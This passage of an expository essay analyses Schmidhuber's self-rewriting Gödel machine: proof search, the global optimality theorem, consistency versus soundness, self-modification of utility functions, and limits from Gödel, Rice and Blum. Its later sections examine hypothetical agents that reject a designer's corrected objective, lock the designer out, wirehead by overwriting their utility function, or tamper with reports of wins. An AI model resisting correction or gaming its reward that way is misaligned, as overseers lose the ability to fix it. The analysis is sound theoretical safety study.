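The proof compares 390 presses with at most 384, so the exact value of a press doesn't matter. If each press gives a reward only with some fixed probability, the proof works for any probability above zero. Even when that probability is unknown, the machine can therefore satisfy the strictest rule for an unknown μ, which requires a proof for every distribution in M.

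The proof would fail under a different kind of uncertainty, where the lever might break after 300 presses. If it does break, the new policy earns only 900 points. The upper bound for waiting is also 900, since there is still time for 300 presses after cycle 240. Waiting forever would still earn only 240 points, but the proof no longer shows that switching at cycle 200 is better.

The choice of t₁ matters less. If a technique picks t₁ = 900, switching is worth 120 points and carrying on at most 102, so the difference is still 18 points. A technique that cannot predict how long its proof will take can therefore set t₁ late enough to allow plenty of time, though each extra cycle loses 1.2 points.

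No real proof search would fit into the first 200 cycles, because each cycle is a single elementary instruction. The example becomes more realistic if each cycle stands for a million processor cycles. The arithmetic stays the same, but the proof must now show that the old program cannot rewrite itself for 40 million processor cycles. That is easy if the delay is written into the code that allocates processor time. It would be much harder if the delay came from the difficulty of finding another proof, because the machine would then have to prove that its own search will not find one sooner.

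In every case, the machine needs a reason to act now instead of later. In Schmidhuber's example, it is 8 pm, the fridge is empty, and the shops close at 8:30. The agent has no time to plan the best route to the supermarket, but it can show that it will go hungry unless it leaves now. It can work out the route on the way. He thinks limited rewrites like this one may often be easier to prove useful than a complete overhaul.

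The lever rewrite could also delete the proof searcher, because the new policy already presses the lever as often as possible. Schmidhuber expects this in what he calls uninteresting environments, where repeating one action forever is the best strategy. In other environments, he expects the machine to keep its searcher and speed up some of its subroutines, or try the proofs in a better order. It might also add useful theorems to its axioms. For instance, if it stored the upper bound on later rewrites as an axiom, it could fetch the bound for its next proof with a single get-axiom instruction.

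### How the searcher divides its time

The lever proof is simple once found, but the machine has to find it by trial and error. The exhaustive search in AIXI(t,l) takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. The initial searcher of a Gödel machine instead searches through programs that write proofs, called proof techniques. A proof that adds up 390 presses one by one contains hundreds of nearly identical lines, but a technique with a short loop can write them all, so the searcher reaches long, repetitive proofs much sooner.

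Schmidhuber calls the method *Bias-Optimal Proof Search*. The bias is a probability distribution P over proof techniques, which the designer chooses in advance. If the techniques are strings of bits, the usual choice gives a technique w of length l(w) the share

P(w) = 2^(−l(w))

A 3-bit technique gets an eighth of the time, and each additional bit halves the share. In this language, no technique is the beginning of another, so the shares add up to at most 1.

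In phase i of the search, the searcher runs every technique w whose share P(w) is at least 2^(−i) for up to 2^i · P(w) steps, then undoes whatever the technique wrote in the scratch area. In phase 20, a 10-bit technique gets up to 1,024 steps and a 20-bit technique gets 1. Both limits double in the next phase. The search therefore doesn't require knowing in advance which technique will work or how long it will take.

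The table shows how long it would take to find a technique whose proof can be written in 1,000 steps, on a processor that carries out a billion steps per second. The times exclude undoing changes.

| Length of technique | Phase in which it finishes | Total steps, at most | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 13 | 2^14 | 16 microseconds |
| 10 bits | 20 | 2^21 | 2 milliseconds |
| 40 bits | 50 | 2^51 | 26 days |
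| 100 bits | 110 | 2^111 | 8 × 10^16 years |

Schmidhuber proves that this search has the best possible order of complexity. If some technique w needs at most f(k) steps to produce a proof of difficulty k, the search needs O(f(k)) steps, meaning at most f(k) times a constant that does not depend on k. That constant is roughly 1/P(w), or 2^(l(w)), which is about 10^30 for a 100-bit technique. The theorem is correct, but it does not rule out every search taking longer than the age of the universe.

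A hundred bits can hold only about 12 letters of ordinary text. The technique has to produce both the switchprog and the proof, although it can copy parts of both from the machine's existing code. The designer can shorten the technique by choosing a language in which common steps of reasoning are single instructions. If this saves 80 bits, the search becomes about 10^24 times faster. Much of the practical work of building a Gödel machine would probably go into choosing this language, and the theorem doesn't help with that choice.

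The theorem also assumes that the technique works whenever it starts. Techniques can read the machine's inputs and its clock, so the same technique may write different proofs at different times. A technique that always uses t₁ = 200 is useless after cycle 200, but one that reads the clock and adds a safety margin can succeed in any phase.

Schmidhuber does not regard the constant as a permanent obstacle, since the machine can replace its searcher. He argues that once the machine has made a useful rewrite early in its life, the limits of the initial search need no longer matter. This argument does not cover the first rewrite, which the initial searcher must find while still subject to the full constant. If the shortest technique that justifies that rewrite is 100 bits long, the machine will wear out long before it finds one.

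Later searches can be faster if the first rewrite leaves the searcher intact. The machine can keep the successful technique and spend half of its search time on techniques that begin with it, and the other half on fresh techniques in case the old one doesn't help. Suppose the first technique has 100 bits and the second consists of the first plus 15 new bits. The searcher then has to find only the new bits, so the constant is about 2^16 instead of 2^115.

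### Attempts to build the machine

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber found the original specification inconvenient for programmers. They objected to the missing link between switchbit and switchprog, and said that a utility function defined as a sum over future cycles is tricky to implement. It was also unclear how the state s should store the reward function, the lifetime and the distribution μ.

Their solution was to describe the future as a list of instructions instead of a series of clock ticks. Programmers call such a list a *continuation*. A greenhouse program that is about to check the temperature might have the continuation {read the thermometer; if it is cold, heat, else wait}. The machine leaves "heat" and "wait" unexpanded until it knows which of them it will execute. Leaving out some subscripts, the new utility function is

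u(s, c) = E[ r(s, env) + u(s′, c′) ]

Here c is the continuation, and s′ and c′ are the state and the continuation after the next instruction. The function thus adds the reward in the present state to the utility of everything that follows, and the sum ends when no instructions are left. Most instructions bring no reward, so most terms are zero. The new target theorem names switchprog directly:

u(s, {wait until t; switchprog}) > u(s, {scheduler})

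The scheduler divides the processor's time between the problem solver and the proof searcher, so the right side again represents continuing as before. In the lever example, the left side is 1,170 and the right side is at most 1,152.

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber describe two ways to find a rewrite that satisfies this condition. A bottom-up search derives theorems from the axioms until one has the right form, much as in the original design. A top-down search starts with a promising candidate, such as a program that applies standard compiler optimizations. It copies the machine's state and runs both continuations on the copy until it can settle the inequality or runs out of time.

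The top-down method seems more practical because it starts with rewrites that are likely to help. However, running the right-hand continuation to the end would mean simulating the rest of the machine's life, including all future proof searches, before the planned switch. In the lever example, that is 800 cycles. A top-down search would therefore still need a shortcut like the upper bound, and a proof that the shortcut is valid.

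The two researchers built a virtual machine (a program that imitates a computer) and invented a programming language for it that lets programs inspect and change themselves. They planned to write the solver, the searcher and the scheduler in this language. They also considered writing an interpreter for the existing language Scheme in Scheme itself, which would need no special machine but would run slowly. In the long run they wanted to use assembly language, where programs can already read and change their own code. The designer would then have to write axioms for the complete instruction set of a real processor.

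They argue that adding a proof searcher to an existing program is always harmless. Before the first rewrite, the searcher only uses a fixed share of the processor's time, perhaps half, which a computer twice as fast makes up for. They also warn that a machine with a badly chosen utility function will develop towards a poor program.

*Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation* (2012), a chapter in Wang and Goertzel's *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence*, focuses on what it means for a program to change itself while it is running. Modern programming languages hide much of a program's internal state to prevent mistakes. To inspect all of its own state, a program needs access to the interpreter that runs it. But that interpreter also has internal state, which only another interpreter could inspect, and so on. Computer scientists call this endless stack of interpreters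 a *reflective tower*.

In Luke Muehlhauser's interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), Steunebrink explained how his system, Sleight, avoids the tower. Sleight has a single interpreter and keeps a stack of saved interpreter states. To move up a floor in the imaginary tower, it takes a state off the stack and continues from there. Steunebrink calls this design a "reflective bungalow". Sleight splits its work into tiny blocks and can interrupt itself between any two of them, so on an ordinary desktop computer it has about 50 million chances per second to inspect its own state. By default, it pauses the process it is inspecting so that the values do not change while it reads them. A process can cripple itself but cannot crash the virtual machine.

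By 2013, a program could examine and rewrite itself at almost any moment, but it still could not prove that it should. Steunebrink was working on describing, inside the system, what each of its instructions does. Schmidhuber calls these descriptions the hardware axioms. Steunebrink considered the rules extremely simple, but saw possible theoretical obstacles, including a theorem by the logician Martin Löb about systems that reason about their own proofs.

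He also did not know how well existing theorem provers would work. They are usually designed to reason about things that do not change, but a Gödel machine's prover has to reason about running code that includes the prover itself, with limited time and memory. The 2011 paper reserves a place in the machine's state for a model of the environment, but it does not provide environment axioms for any real task or report a target theorem that the machine proved.

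In the blog post *Godel Machines*, Michael Zhang considers the proof searcher the hard part and the problem solver little more than a starting point. He writes that assuming a searcher that can compute expected utility "almost feels like cheating", because building one must be as hard as building a general AI. The lever example partly addresses this objection, since the machine needed only a bound on the expected utility of carrying on and never computed the value itself. But a person thought of that bound, and no published implementation shows that a searcher could have found it in a reasonable time.

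Steunebrink told Muehlhauser that he was not too optimistic about programming an "ultimate algorithm", starting it and waiting for results. Alongside the Gödel machine, he was working on AERA, a system meant to grow from a small initial program. He thought people might have to raise such systems somewhat like children, testing and correcting them regularly.

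## What the proof guarantees, and when the machine may change its objective

Steunebrink expected people to keep correcting such systems, but Schmidhuber claims that every rewrite a Gödel machine carries out is *globally optimal*.

### The global optimality theorem

Schmidhuber's Theorem 4.1 applies to any formalizable u and assumes that A is consistent. If the machine runs a switchprog because it has proved a target theorem, then starting that switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce an alternative later.

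Theorem 4.1 has a one-paragraph proof. The utility of letting the old program continue already accounts for every switchprog it might find later, even if there are infinitely many. If A is consistent, the machine could not have proved that switching is better when waiting was at least as good. The target theorem therefore already compares switching now with waiting, and Theorem 4.1 adds only that what the machine has proved is true.

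A rewrite can be "globally optimal" even when a better program exists. In the lever example, switching earned 1,170 points and waiting earned at most 1,152. A switchprog that installed the same policy in 10 cycles instead of 20 would have earned 1,185. The slower one still counts as globally optimal because the old program could not have installed any alternative before cycle 240. In the Serious Science lecture, Schmidhuber makes the stronger claim that the proof implies there are no better alternative rewrites, but the faster installation is a counterexample.

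The guarantee is worth even less with a poor searcher. Suppose the axioms imply that the old program stops searching at cycle 200. Waiting would then earn only the old policy's 240 points. A switchprog that takes 20 cycles to install, deletes the searcher and presses the lever every 9 cycles instead of every 10 would earn 258 points. The machine can prove this rewrite useful, and it is globally optimal in the sense of Theorem 4.1, although pressing every 2 cycles would earn 1,170 points.

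A good searcher causes the opposite problem, because a rewrite must be more useful than waiting for the searcher to find a better one. A commenter on the forum post *AI reflection problem* infers that the first rewrite will probably look like an immediate jump to optimality, and wonders whether the machine would ever find such a rewrite.

A less ambitious design in the same discussion avoids this difficulty. A program M searches for proofs and never changes itself. Whenever it proves that some other program O′ would earn more than the acting program O, it replaces O with O′. M keeps searching whether or not it makes the switch, so it only has to compare O′ with O. In the lever example, it compares 1,170 with 240 and needs no bound on later rewrites. However, M might spend 20 cycles installing a small improvement just before it finds a large one. It also cannot speed up its own search, though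 the commenter points out that it could install an O that modifies itself.

Schmidhuber often heard the objection that a target theorem covers only the first rewrite and cannot stop later ones from doing damage. He replies that the utility of switching depends on everything the new program will do, including its own rewrites. If switchprog installs a careless proof checker, the expected damage lowers the utility of switching.

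But the proof covers only the total, so a later rewrite can still be harmful. If the lever machine's new program were certain to make a bad rewrite in cycle 500 that lost 10 points, switching would be worth 1,160 points. That is more than 1,152, so the machine could still prove the target theorem.

### Accepting rewrites that are only as good

In the relaxed version of the target theorem, ≥ replaces >. Theorem 4.1 then guarantees only that switching is at least as good as waiting.

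This allows rewrites that make no difference to u. If running instructions does not lower u, the machine can swap two equally fast subroutines and later swap them back. It can also delete a log that the designer relies on, as long as u does not depend on the log. The strict version blocks a rewrite that only deletes the log, but not one that also raises u. Hibbard requires a strict increase in his own model of self-modification, and asks why an agent would bother to modify itself for no improvement.

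The relaxed version is most dangerous when the machine has nothing left to gain or lose. Suppose the axioms imply that the lever is permanently broken and no other rewards or costs remain, so every future is worth 0 points. Since 0 ≥ 0, the machine can prove the relaxed target theorem for any switchprog, including one that smashes the greenhouse glass with its robot arm. Under the strict version, it would keep its old program.

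### Whether consistency is enough

The proof of Theorem 4.1 uses consistency to infer that a statement is true because the machine has proved it, but this inference requires soundness. In the miswired greenhouse, the axioms were consistent, but the machine proved a false target theorem because one environment axiom was false. The inference can also fail when every axiom about the hardware and the environment is true.

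Consistency does guarantee the truth of some theorems, such as those of the form "no whole number has property P", where a program can check any given number for P. If such a theorem were false, some number, perhaps 5,012, would have P. A system that contains ordinary arithmetic could prove this by carrying out the check, and would then contradict its own theorem. So if a consistent A proves a statement of this form, the statement is true.

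The same argument does not work for "some number has property P". If no number has P, A can prove this for each number separately, but no finite list of these proofs covers all numbers. A can therefore be consistent and still falsely prove that some number has P.

An example comes from Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for whole numbers. Gödel showed that if it is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. Adding the axiom "Peano arithmetic proves a contradiction" therefore leaves it consistent, because if the new axiom led to a contradiction, Peano arithmetic could prove its own consistency. The added axiom is almost certainly false. Wolfram, in *Consistency [in axiom systems]* notes that the axioms of set theory imply that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and that mathematicians in practice take set theory to be consistent.

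Suppose a lever machine with unlimited memory runs forever and has this false axiom in A. Its lever is worn and will yield only 10 more points. A sponsor offers 100 points for a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of Peano arithmetic. The old program stops looking for rewrites at cycle 200, so keeping it is worth 10 points. A switchprog would abandon the lever and check every possible proof in order of length. A implies that one of them proves 0 = 1, so the machine can prove that switching is worth 100 points.

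The machine switches, and because the search never ends, it loses the 10 points from the lever and earns nothing. Its axioms about the lever, the processor and the sponsor are all true. They don't make A inconsistent, because arithmetic can describe this simple machine and its surroundings as a computation. No observation will reveal the mistake, since even after a billion cycles A still implies that the contradiction is further along the list.

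A designer would not add this axiom on purpose but could overlook a less obvious false one in a long list of mathematical axioms. The guarantee in Theorem 4.1 therefore requires A to be sound for target theorems, meaning that every target theorem A proves is true.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, state this requirement explicitly for a similar design. Their agent has a fallback policy and a component that suggests other actions. The agent takes a suggested action only if it comes with a valid proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. They conclude that the agent does at least as well as its fallback if the theorems of its axiom system are true. They then ask how such an agent could trust a successor's proofs.

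The same paper contains a result that shows when consistency is nearly enough. Take a discounted utility function with rewards between 0 and 1, and suppose that a program can calculate the expected rewards, the weights and the sum of the weights exactly. The new program is then at least as good as the old one if and only if, for all T and T′,

(new program's weighted rewards up to T) + (all weights after T) ≥ (old program's weighted rewards up to T′)

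The left side is calculated as if the new program earns the maximum after T, and the right side as if the old program earns nothing after T′. Checking the inequality for any pair of T and T′ therefore requires only a finite calculation. Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the new program earns nothing in the first three cycles, it can earn at most 1/8 in total. If the old program earns 1 in the first cycle, it already has 1/2. The inequality therefore fails for T = 3 and T′ = 1, and A can prove this.

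With such a utility function, a consistent A can never prove that a worse program is better, or even as good. It can still prove that an equally good program is better. If the worn lever had no points left and the sponsor's prize were 1 point, A would imply that the search would succeed at some distant time and was therefore worth slightly more than 0. Both options would actually be worth exactly 0, so the rewrite would not change the utility.

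The table shows what A guarantees about a target theorem with > if A is consistent and its axioms about the hardware and environment are true.

| Utility function | What consistency guarantees |
|---|---|
| Known finite lifetime, exactly calculable values | The new program is better |
| Endless life, discounted rewards, exactly calculable as above | The new program is at least as good |
| Endless life, undiscounted rewards | Nothing in general |

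A designer who has doubts about the mathematics in A therefore has a reason to choose a fixed lifetime or discounting.

### Replacing the utility function

Switchprog may overwrite u, but Schmidhuber says the machine must first prove the rewrite useful according to its *present* utility function. Suppose a bogus utility function awards a million points for every cycle in which the lever machine does nothing. A program that followed it would stop pressing the lever and earn 0 points under the present u, so the machine would reject it.

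The machine can change the text of u, but only if the change raises its expected score under the old u. If the machine loses points for each instruction it runs and u takes a long time to evaluate, a shorter formula that ranks programs in the same way saves points. A machine that deletes its proof searcher may no longer need u, and can use the memory for something else.

The same rule protects a mistaken objective. Suppose the designer of a greenhouse machine wants the air between 18 and 22 degrees Celsius, but Temp(t) gives the temperature in Fahrenheit. The machine then tries to keep the air between about −8 and −6 degrees Celsius. On a frosty night, it expects that leaving the heater off will put the air in this range for 900 of the next 1,000 cycles, which is worth 900 points.

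The designer notices the mistake and sends a corrected utility function. If the machine adopted the correction, it would turn on the heater and earn almost nothing under its present u, so it rejects the correction for the same reason it rejects the bogus objective. If the axioms also describe the greenhouse door and what the designer will do after coming in, the machine may even be able to prove that it should lock the door.

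Hibbard proves a similar result for agents that do not search for proofs. An agent will not change its utility function or its discounting if it evaluates possible modifications by its present utility function and modifies itself only when doing so strictly increases value. He notes that this agrees with Schmidhuber's conclusion.

### How an agent evaluates a change to its own goals

Whether an agent keeps its utility function depends on how it calculates the value of changing it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a model in which one part of each action affects the world and the other selects the agent's next policy or utility function. The agent can make any such change at any time. Utility in each cycle lies between 0 and 1, and each cycle counts γ times as much as the one before.

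They define three kinds of agent:

- A *hedonistic* agent evaluates each future cycle by the utility function it will have at that time.
- An *ignorant* agent evaluates the future by its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on following its present policy whatever it changes.
- A *realistic* agent evaluates the future by its present utility function and correctly predicts how it will act after the change.

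In one example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in the text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that good play earns 0.6 per cycle and careless play earns 0.1, and that γ = 0.9, so the weights add up to 10. The agent makes one last good move while changing its utility function, then plays carelessly from then on.

| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of the change |
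|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that these preferences hold in general. For a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that returns 1 is always optimal. An ignorant agent is indifferent between self-modifications, so it may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts chooses actions that are just as good when judged by the original utility function.

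The proof of the last result works through one cycle at a time. If the policy in use is still optimal under the original utility function, it will not replace itself with a policy that would act worse after some observation. Every observation has a positive probability, so the replacement would have strictly lower expected value than going back to the original policy. The next policy must therefore act optimally too, and the argument repeats. The new policy may still contain bad instructions for situations that never arise.

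Everitt and colleagues show that *every* optimal policy makes only harmless changes, even when the agent breaks ties arbitrarily. This is stronger than Hibbard's result that *some* optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified.

A Gödel machine usually resembles the realistic agent, because the target theorem applies the present u to both futures and accounts for what the new code would do. However, it normally starts with a poor policy, so the result about optimal starting policies does not apply directly. If A is sound for target theorems, the machine guarantees only that each rewrite is better than waiting, as measured by the present u.

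A careless utility axiom can make the machine hedonistic. Suppose the axiom defines u as "the output of the program stored in bits 500 to 900". A switchprog could overwrite those bits with a program that always returns a million, and the machine could prove that this raises u. Schmidhuber's answer about bogus objectives holds only if the axiom states the function itself, not where the machine stores it.

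Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent's observations do not depend on its self-modifications. Without this assumption, even a realistic agent may have a reason to change its goals. For example, if a customer gives 5,000 points to any machine whose memory contains a certain utility function, the old function may rate installing the new one as the best choice. Their result also does not rule out the chess agent tampering with the board program so that it reports wins, which is the same problem as the thermometer in the flask.

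They list three further problems for realistic agents. Such an agent resists corrections to a badly specified utility function. If it is meant to learn by gradually changing its utility function, it prefers to stop learning. It may also remove routines that make it explore at random, because these usually lower its expected utility.

Dewey's value learner avoids the problem with learning because its one fixed utility function contains the rule for interpreting evidence. The designer of the Fahrenheit greenhouse could similarly have defined u from the start as the number of cycles within whatever range they last requested. The machine would then accept the correction, but it would also have a reason to influence what the designer requests.

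### Storing the axioms and the objective as read-only data

Making A and u read-only would prevent the machine from changing them, which seems to settle the matter. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) describe a self-improving program with this feature in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* and claim that it is equivalent to a Gödel machine.

Their program simulates its own source code for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified version of itself. To match the Gödel machine, they replace the general evaluator with one that accepts a rewrite only if the simulation has produced a valid proof of a target theorem. They also replace the modification routine with Schmidhuber's proof searcher and supply A and u as "read-only parameters".

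They call two systems equivalent if they start with the same code, go through the same sequence of rewritten programs, and respond identically to the same inputs between rewrites. They argue that each Gödel machine has an equivalent program of their kind and vice versa, so Schmidhuber's optimality guarantee also applies to their programs. In their proof, they infer from the consistency of A that a proved target theorem compares utilities correctly, so their proof has the same gap as Schmidhuber's.

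The read-only parameters also cause a problem for the claim of equivalence. A program that cannot write to A or u cannot add theorems to its axioms or shorten the formula for u, as a Gödel machine can. However, Zhang and colleagues remark that rewrites can change the part of the program that contains the text of A, as in the Gödel machine, and that only the evaluator protects it. This makes equivalence more plausible, but A is then not really read-only. They also say that the program cannot rewrite the external reward stream, which protects the reward signal but not the formula that determines how the signal affects u.

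Elsewhere in the paper, they conclude that a program cannot contain an absolutely secure safety rule, because some sequence of self-modifications can rewrite any part of the source code. Their proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change, so it shows that a rule is only as secure as the evaluator. It does not show that a Gödel machine would ever find a proof that justifies removing a particular rule. They argue that a rule can be unconditional only if something outside the program enforces it.

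Physically locking the memory that holds u would not stop the machine from changing its objective, because a switchprog could write a different utility function elsewhere and install a program that uses it. To prevent this, the designer would also have to lock the routine that checks proofs and make sure that no program could change the code without going through that routine. The machine could then no longer improve every part of itself.

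A complete lock on the objective would also make the Fahrenheit mistake permanent unless someone outside the machine had a key. In the greenhouse, the designer could use the key to install the Celsius version without the machine's consent. But if the machine's axioms described the key and how the designer intended to use it, the machine would still have a reason to keep the designer away from the lock. Some later systems, which test rewrites instead of proving them useful, deliberately change their evaluators as the programs improve.

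## Useful rewrites that cannot be proved

The proof requirement blocks good rewrites as well as bad ones. In the lever example, a delay of 20 cycles made the proof fail, although the rewrite may still have been useful. A tighter bound solved that problem. But some useful rewrites have no proof in A, and Gödel's incompleteness theorems show how to construct such a rewrite.

### Gödel's two theorems

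Both theorems apply to every axiom system that contains a modest amount of arithmetic, which A needs in order to reason about rewards and programs. In outline, following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they are:

1. If the system is consistent, its language contains statements that the system can neither prove nor disprove.
2. If the system is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

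The proof of the first theorem assigns a code number to every formula and every proof, so that "this is a proof of that sentence" becomes a statement about numbers. The same method of self-reference used in self-printing programs and Tarski's sentence L then yields a sentence G that A proves equivalent to "A does not prove G".

If A proved G, it could also prove "A proves G", because checking a proof is mechanical. That statement is equivalent to the negation of G, so A would be inconsistent. Therefore, if A is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true. If A is consistent but has a false axiom, it might still disprove G, but in 1936 the logician J. Barkley Rosser found a slightly different sentence that A can neither prove nor disprove if it is consistent.

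The second theorem follows because most of this argument can be formalized in A, so A proves "if A is consistent, then G". If A also proved its own consistency, it would prove G by modus ponens, which a consistent A cannot do.

Neither theorem identifies a truth that is beyond all proof. Another system can prove G, if only by taking it as an axiom.

### A rewrite that is better if the axioms are consistent

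Let q be a program that goes through all proofs from A in order of length and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If A is consistent, q never halts. A machine has a button that works only in cycle 201, and its utility depends on whether q would ever halt:

| | A is consistent | A is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Press the button | 1 | 0 |
| Leave it alone | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The old program never presses the button. A proof technique has written a switchprog that would take over at t₁ = 200 and press the button immediately. Any later rewrite would come too late, so keeping the old program is worth exactly 1/2, and A can prove this.

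A can also prove that the target theorem holds if and only if A is consistent. If A is consistent, pressing is better but A cannot prove it, so the machine gets only 1/2. If A is inconsistent, pressing is worse, but A proves that it is better because an inconsistent system proves everything, so the machine would press the button given enough time. The relaxed target theorem, with ≥, leads to the same result.

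A person who was 99% confident in A would press the button, for an expected 0.99 points. The machine cannot reason this way under the textbook axioms of probability. Those axioms cover events that may or may not happen, such as rain, but A's consistency does not vary. Its probability is 1 if A is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and A can't prove which.

Schmidhuber accepts that even a Gödel machine with unlimited computing power must ignore improvements it cannot prove useful, and he calls examples built to exploit this "pathological". The button is artificial, but Löb's theorem causes difficulties in a more natural case, when a machine considers a successor that will act on theorems of A.

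### Adding the missing axiom

The designer can add "A is consistent" as an axiom, which gives a larger system A₁. The program q still looks for contradictions in A, so A₁ proves the target theorem in a few lines. If A is consistent, the machine presses the button and earns 1 point. The machine could not have added the axiom itself to win this point, because it would first have had to prove that pressing was better.

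But A₁ cannot prove its own consistency, so a second button that depends on contradictions in A₁ again leaves the machine unable to prove a useful rewrite useful. The designer can add "A₁ is consistent" to get A₂, but a third button will create the same problem for A₂. No consistent extension of A is complete as long as a program can recognize the axioms.

Adding the axiom "A is consistent" can also do harm, even when it is true. Suppose A consists of Peano arithmetic and the false axiom "Peano arithmetic proves a contradiction", as in the example with the sponsor. This system is consistent. But A contains Peano arithmetic and proves that Peano arithmetic leads to a contradiction, so A also proves that A itself does. Adding "A is consistent" therefore makes the system inconsistent, and the machine can then prove any rewrite useful. Before adding the axiom, the designer needs reason to believe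 that A is sound, not just consistent.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem in 1953 about properties of the function a program computes, such as "the output is always even". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

No program can always tell whether a greenhouse control program will keep the vent shut forever. For any program q, let r be a control program that, in each cycle t, runs q for t steps, then keeps the vent shut if q is still running and opens it if q has halted. The vent stays shut forever exactly when q never halts, so a program that could always tell whether r keeps it shut would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

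The same example yields safe programs that A cannot prove safe. Suppose a consistent A could prove the safety of every r that keeps the vent shut. A computer could then find out whether q halts by running q while searching for a proof that r is safe. Eventually either q would halt or the search would find a proof, which would again solve the halting problem.

Rice's theorem thus rules out a gate that correctly classifies all programs by what they compute, but it still allows proofs about particular programs. Programmers prove that particular sorting programs sort correctly, although "sorts correctly" is a property that Rice's theorem covers. The theorem also does not apply to every question about speed. A computer can find out whether a program answers a given input within 100 steps by running it for 100 steps.

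Schmidhuber writes that only trivial improvements may be provably useful under the "extreme notion of triviality" in Rice's theorem, but that scientists regard many such results as far from trivial. He concedes more than he has to, because a property can be undecidable for programs in general and still be easy to prove for the one program the machine is about to install.

### Blum's speed-up theorem

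Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem of 1967 shows that some problems have no fastest program, so a machine that keeps improving its software for such a problem will never reach one. In the version in *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020), for every program that solves such a problem, there is another that takes only about the logarithm of the first program's number of steps. If the first takes 2^1000 steps, the second takes about 1,000. The second can be sped up in the same way, and so on without end. The theorem also holds for any larger speed-up that a program can compute.

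Each speed-up may fail on finitely many inputs. Problems that allow such large speed-ups are extremely hard. If a program took 2^(2^n) steps on n-digit inputs, three speed-ups would leave about log n steps, too few to read the input.

*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* adds that no program can compute the sequence of ever faster programs. A search through all proofs is itself a program, so if a sound A could prove every speed-up in the sequence, the search would compute the sequence. At some point, therefore, there is a faster program that A cannot prove to be a faster replacement.

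Hutter avoids the problem by ignoring programs without a proof of correctness. His method is as fast as any program that provably solves the problem within a provable time limit, apart from a factor of 5 and some additional time. A Gödel machine also ignores unproved speed-ups, so Blum's theorem does not make it install anything bad. The theorem does mean that for some tasks the machine can never reach a final, fastest version.

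### Whether a finite life removes the problem

Schmidhuber's main reply is that the infinite domains in Rice's theorem are irrelevant to a machine that encounters a limited number of events in a limited lifetime. The reply works well against Blum's theorem, because a speed-up may fail on finitely many inputs, and these could include every input the machine will ever receive. The faster programs also keep getting longer, so they may not fit into the machine's memory.

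It also works against the vent example. If the machine lives for 1,000 cycles, A can determine whether the vent opens in that time by following q for 1,000 steps. But a finite number of cases can still be far too many to check. A machine that receives one bit of input per cycle for 1,000 cycles has 2^1000, or about 10^301, possible input histories.

A version of the button for a finite life awards 1 point if no proof of 0 = 1 from A has fewer than n symbols, and 0 otherwise. Logicians call the claim that no such proof exists a bounded consistency statement. If A is consistent, it can prove this statement for any given n by checking every string of fewer than n symbols, so the second incompleteness theorem no longer rules out a proof. The remaining question is how long the proof has to be.

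Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, reviews how long a system's proof of its own bounded consistency must be. Bounded consistency means that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. Harvey Friedman showed in 1979 that the system's proof of this must have at least n^ε symbols, where ε is a positive number that depends on the system. If ε were 1/2, the proof for n = 10^12 would need at least a million symbols. The argument resembles Gödel's, but uses a sentence equivalent to "I have no proof of at most n symbols". A consistent system cannot prove this sentence in n symbols or fewer, yet the sentence follows from bounded consistency by a short argument. The proof of bounded consistency therefore cannot be very short.

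Pudlák showed that Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms of set theory and many other systems can each prove that they have no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than n symbols, in a proof whose length grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A proof with fewer than n symbols can contain only formulas of limited complexity. Tarski's theorem prevents a system A from defining truth for all its sentences, but A can define it for these formulas. A can then prove that the axioms used are true, that the rules preserve truth and that 0 = 1 is false, without checking every string of fewer than n symbols.

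For some systems with finitely many axioms and a proof rule that shortens certain arguments, the shortest proof has between n/(log n)² and n symbols, apart from constant factors. For n = 10^12, that is between about 600 million and a trillion symbols. If the constants are near 1, a machine that lives for 100 million cycles and writes one symbol per cycle cannot finish the proof, so it cannot make the rewrite even though its finite life makes the target theorem provable.

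A stronger axiom makes the proof much shorter. A₁ has an axiom stating that no proof of any length leads from A to a contradiction, so a proof in A₁ only has to substitute the number n into that axiom. The length of this proof grows with the number of digits in n, and 10^12 has 40 binary digits.

However, A may be unable to provide comparable reassurance about A₁. Pudlák conjectures that A's proofs of bounded consistency for A₁ grow faster than any fixed power of n, a conjecture that *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) also discusses. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) explains that if such a result held, any proof accepted by someone who trusts only a weaker system would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself. Such a proof might not persuade them to stop looking for contradictions.

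Nobody has proved the conjecture, and a proof would also settle the open problem of whether P differs from NP. The conjecture does not apply to every extra axiom. Pudlák reports an unpublished result by Pavel Hrubeš that A cannot prove some true axioms, yet can prove fairly briefly the bounded consistency of the system formed by adding them to A.

Schmidhuber also replies that humans face the same limits, but this too is true only of people who never act without a proof. A person who trusts A can press the original button and risk being wrong. An ordinary program that treats "A is consistent" as 99% likely can do the same.

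### Finding out why no proof turns up

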